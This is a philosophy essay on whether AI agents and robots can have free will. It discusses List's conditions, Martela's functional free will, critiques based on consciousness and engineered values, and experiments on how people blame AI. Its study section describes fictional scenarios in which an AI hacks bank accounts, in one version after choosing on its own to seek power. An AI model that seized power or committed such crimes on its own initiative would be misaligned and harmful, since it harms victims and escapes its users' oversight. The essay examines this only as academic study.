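List's second condition looks like the hardest for a machine to meet. Some compatibilists drop it. Dennett, for example, discusses the church reformer Martin Luther, who refused to withdraw his criticisms and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett thinks Luther acted freely even though he couldn't have acted otherwise. List replies that Luther could have acted otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. List therefore keeps the condition, so he has to explain how a deterministic system can satisfy it.

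His explanation depends on levels of description. At the lowest level, a robot consists of many electronic operations, and its exact state allows only one next state. At a higher level, it has beliefs, goals and options. Many different electronic states can correspond to the same higher-level state, and they needn't all lead to the same action.

Suppose that eight electronic states, m₁ to m₈, all amount to the higher-level state M, in which the kitchen robot believes that the counter is wet and the pans are dirty, and wants both clean. From five of the eight it wipes the counter next, and from the other three it washes the pans. If all eight are equally likely, then

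P(wipes the counter | m₁) = 1

P(wipes the counter | M) = 5/8

Anyone who knows the robot's electronic state can be certain what it will do. Given only its beliefs and goals, either action is possible, and about 0.95 bits of uncertainty remain. List argues that the higher level, that of beliefs and goals, is the relevant one because choosing is something agents do, and there are no agents at the level of electronic operations. Our best account of the robot at the higher level may therefore be indeterministic even though its circuits are deterministic.

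A sceptic could object that List's account creates alternatives only by ignoring information. A rolling die also has six possible results if we ignore its exact motion, and dice don't choose. List can answer that a die fails his first condition because it isn't an intentional agent. He can add that the sceptic's objection also applies to people, whose neurons might allow only one next state too.

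The cup robot is a more awkward case because it always takes the route with the higher expected utility, which is why it went the long way round to avoid the dog. Its beliefs and goals allow only one action, so moving up a level doesn't open any alternatives. List's discussion of predictability suggests how he would respond. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants, as his friends can predict, but he holds that he still faces a choice. Explaining why someone took one option requires mentioning the others they could have taken, just as explaining the robot's detour requires saying that it compared two routes.

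On this reading, the short route is an alternative because the robot evaluated it, even though the robot would take it only if it had different values. This is a modest kind of possibility, and people who think a free choice requires a really open future will not accept it. The robot could have taken the short route in roughly the sense that, according to List, Luther could have withdrawn his criticisms.

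Two options are enough for a choice, so the cup robot can already choose between its two routes. A longer list of chores only gives the kitchen robot more options. List says that the scope for choice can be richer or narrower, and that judgments of free will may therefore come in degrees, so he could allow that the kitchen robot has somewhat more free will than the cup robot.

### What makes the difference to an action

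List's third condition separates actions from things that merely happen to an agent. He calls a mental state the "difference-making" cause of an action if the agent would not perform the action without that state, and would perform it with that state in other similar circumstances. In his example, he would not have raised his arm to vote if he had not intended to vote yes, and with that intention he would have raised it even if his neurons had been arranged slightly differently.

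We can test the kitchen robot in the same way. Suppose the robot rolls past the wet counter after an engineer deletes its record of the spill, but wipes the counter once the engineer restores the record, even under different lighting. Whether it wipes the counter then depends on the record. If a short circuit jerks the robot's arm and knocks a cloth across the counter, the movement doesn't depend on any belief or goal. The cup robot passes the same test if it reaches for wherever it represents the cup as being.

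The design of some recent robots seems to fit this condition. For example, the Physical Intelligence model writes its own subtasks, and changing a subtask would change what the arm does, so the subtask is what List calls a "control variable". But a system can represent a goal correctly without the goal controlling everything it does. In several of Menon and colleagues' trading agents, the goal seems to have controlled share purchases but not sales. A long task with a large record may provide more opportunities for this kind of failure. If so, a broad standing instruction could leave a robot with less control over its actions.

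List does connect freedom of action with the kind of task when he discusses initiative. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that machines don't act on their own, because people initiate, supervise and manage what they do. List accepts that many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them, but compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He thinks a system can have free will while it is making choices, and that how much initiative it can take depends on how complex, flexible and long-term its objectives are. He imagines a military drone that monitors a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody has defined beforehand. By this standard, the kitchen robot has more initiative than the cup robot, but both could meet the three conditions while they are at work.

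### Voyager and the assassin drone

List offers these conditions as a framework and does not claim that any current system meets them. Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that AI agents built from language models with memory, planning and the means to act already have what he calls functional free will. We determine whether an entity has this kind of free will by asking what we must assume to explain its observed behaviour.

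Martela applies the conditions to Voyager, the Minecraft agent that proposed its own next tasks, and to Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. The Debrief's *Does ‘Minecraft’ Have Free Will?* quotes his claim that the "best (and only viable)" explanation of both assumes that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. According to *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an announcement from Aalto University, where he works, Martela thinks the conclusion applies broadly to currently available agents of this type.

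According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, an agent has alternatives as long as internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, give it several real options. He doesn't claim that AI agents escape cause and effect, or that free will makes them morally responsible. He calls free will one of the key conditions for responsibility but not a sufficient one, and says that AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one.

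Voyager is a reasonable candidate because it revised programs that failed, which the blue-shooting robot never does. But "only viable" is a strong claim, since researchers can read Voyager's prompts and saved programs, and could explain some of its behaviour by the instruction to propose a task that wasn't too hard. Spitenik is even weaker evidence because it is a fictional drone, and whoever describes it decides how flexibly it behaves.

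Voyager had a very broad standing instruction, while an assassin's assignment is usually much narrower. Martela reaches the same conclusion about both, so his argument doesn't make free will depend on a broad goal.

List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but would avoid the phrase "functional free will". Martela contrasts functional with physical free will, which may give the impression that the functional kind is inferior. List holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind for it to be inferior to.

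### Consciousness and caring about a goal

Both robots may feel nothing when they finish their work. List doesn't think this matters for free will. He considers a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but has no experiences, and concludes that it could meet all three conditions for free will. A being that had experiences but controlled nothing would not meet all three.

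*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, which is the flexible pursuit of fixed goals without human intervention at the time. Strong free will, in their view, also requires the ability to revise ultimate goals on the basis of values, and caring about values depends on conscious experience and on emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. They add that moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and access to one's reasons. They place all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy. Both household robots would belong there too, because making a fixed goal broader doesn't make it easier to revise.

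They also worry about "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which developers blame the machine for its decisions. List's account doesn't support that excuse, because he separates free will from responsibility. He thinks that great apes probably have free will without the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. But public discussion can easily blur this distinction. Aalto University's announcement suggests that responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself", a stronger claim than Martela's own statement there that free will is not sufficient for responsibility.

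The critique supports the link with consciousness partly by citing studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. This is evidence of how people use the term "free will", but they could be mistaken about what free will requires. The critics also need to show that an agent must have feelings to revise its goals. The design outlined in *Free agents*, for example, would update its values through reasoning and learning, and nothing in the outline depends on the agent having emotions. The critics could reply that such an agent wouldn't care about the values it adjusts. That may be true, but it doesn't seem to show that the agent isn't choosing.

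People who agree that free will should fit a scientific view of the world also disagree about consciousness. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, treats free will as a control system that embodied agents evolved to cope with social life. His six requirements nevertheless include "endogenous drive" and "experiential ownership", neither of which is among List's requirements.

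### Engineered values

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that a robot might not be autonomous or morally responsible even if it had everything these critics ask for, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. Their reason is the way the robot would have acquired those capacities.

Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot resembles brainwashing more than it resembles growing up. They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean can't persuade Beth to change, so he hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects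 on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, an agent's autonomy depends on its history as well as its present state.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes, parents and chance shape people's characters too, but they argue that the kind of influence matters. Parents and teachers usually leave a child able to question what they taught, whereas Beth's brainwashers bypassed her judgment. Mele calls a value compelled if the agent's own psychology prevents her from doing anything that would enable her to shed it, and she did not arrange this herself.

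A new robot has no judgment to bypass. Mele covers this possibility by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it can't shed, which he calls "compelled innate" attitudes. Hakli and Mäkelä apply the idea to robots. Even a robot that learns most of what it knows needs an initial objective, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motivation to learn. Somebody has to install that objective, and the robot apparently can't get rid of it. They contrast this with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but then begins to doubt what he is doing and ends up as a peace activist.

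The story of Beth makes the argument seem more secure than it is. Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of a compelled value doesn't have to be an agent. Evolution could then compel values too, and people are born with drives, such as the aversion to pain, that few of them can shed. If such drives destroy autonomy, people aren't autonomous either. If they don't, it must be because people can reflect on and revise many of the values they build on those drives, as the mercenary did. A robot that could do the same should also count as autonomous, whoever made it. The objection therefore depends more on whether the robot can revise its values than on the fact that engineers built it.

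Beth, too, still makes choices. She decides which problem to work on and how to answer a critic, and nothing in Mele's story stops her from meeting List's three conditions. But she has lost her say in the values that guide those decisions. Her history is a good reason to deny that her new way of life is really hers, and perhaps to excuse her for some of its consequences, but it doesn't show that she never selects one action over another for a reason.

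On this view, a broader goal could make an agent less independent. If the brainwashers had only given Beth a passion for one weekly seminar, most of her life would still reflect her own values. Because they reordered all her priorities, the dean's wishes now shape nearly everything she does. Similarly, a robot told to "keep the kitchen clean" follows an installed goal the whole time it works, while one told to "carry this cup to the sink" does so for only two minutes.

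The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a rival test that doesn't depend on history. Roughly, people act freely when they act on a desire they want to be moved by. An addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it fails this test, but someone who takes up the piano and is glad to want to play passes. Hakli and Mäkelä quote a similar idea from Gerald Dworkin, who defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and either identify with them or change them.

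Beth passes Frankfurt's test, since she approves of her new devotion to work. Anyone who agrees with Mele that she isn't autonomous should therefore conclude that endorsement is not enough for autonomy. The kitchen robot, by contrast, pursues cleanliness but has no attitude towards pursuing it. An engineer could add a line of code that reports approval, but the report would mean little unless the robot could also withhold approval and act differently as a result. A robot with that ability could apply it to narrow goals as well as broad ones. For example, it might approve of carrying a cup to the sink but disapprove of being in charge of the kitchen.

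### How people judge a machine's part in what happens

People's intuitions depend strongly on how much an instruction leaves open. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with English-speaking participants in the UK and US. Participants read a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts and people lost money, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved.

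One study divided about 160 participants among three versions of a story about an AI and its user. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose hacking. In the third, the AI decided by itself to seek power, concluded that money would help, and chose hacking. The first version closely matches a narrow instruction, and the second a general one. The table gives the average ratings.

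| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User set the goal and the means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User set the goal, AI chose the means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

In each version, the AI's and the user's causal ratings differed by a statistically significant and moderate amount, between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. The AI's causal rating was much higher when it chose the means than when the user dictated them. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. Participants seem to have treated an AI following a general instruction much like one that had set its own goal, though philosophers usually regard these as very different kinds of autonomy.

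The first two versions also differ in whether the user asks for a crime. Only the user who specifies hacking does, so some of the change in the ratings may reflect the user's guilt rather than the AI's freedom. A version about two lawful ways of cleaning a kitchen would help separate these explanations, but Carro and Lagnado tested only harmful outcomes.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human to make money. When the instruction specified hacking, the human who carried it out received an average causal rating of 84.4, compared with 62.2 for an AI in the same position. They suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse. When the instruction left the method open, the human received 92.7 and the AI 79.5, a smaller difference.

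These studies measured how people judge fictional events, not whether a working AI system has free will. The ratings may help predict how a jury would react to a robot that had caused harm, but they can't show whether the robot made a choice.

The causal ratings also depended on how the researchers described the AI. In another study, the user again asked only for money, but the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's average causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0.
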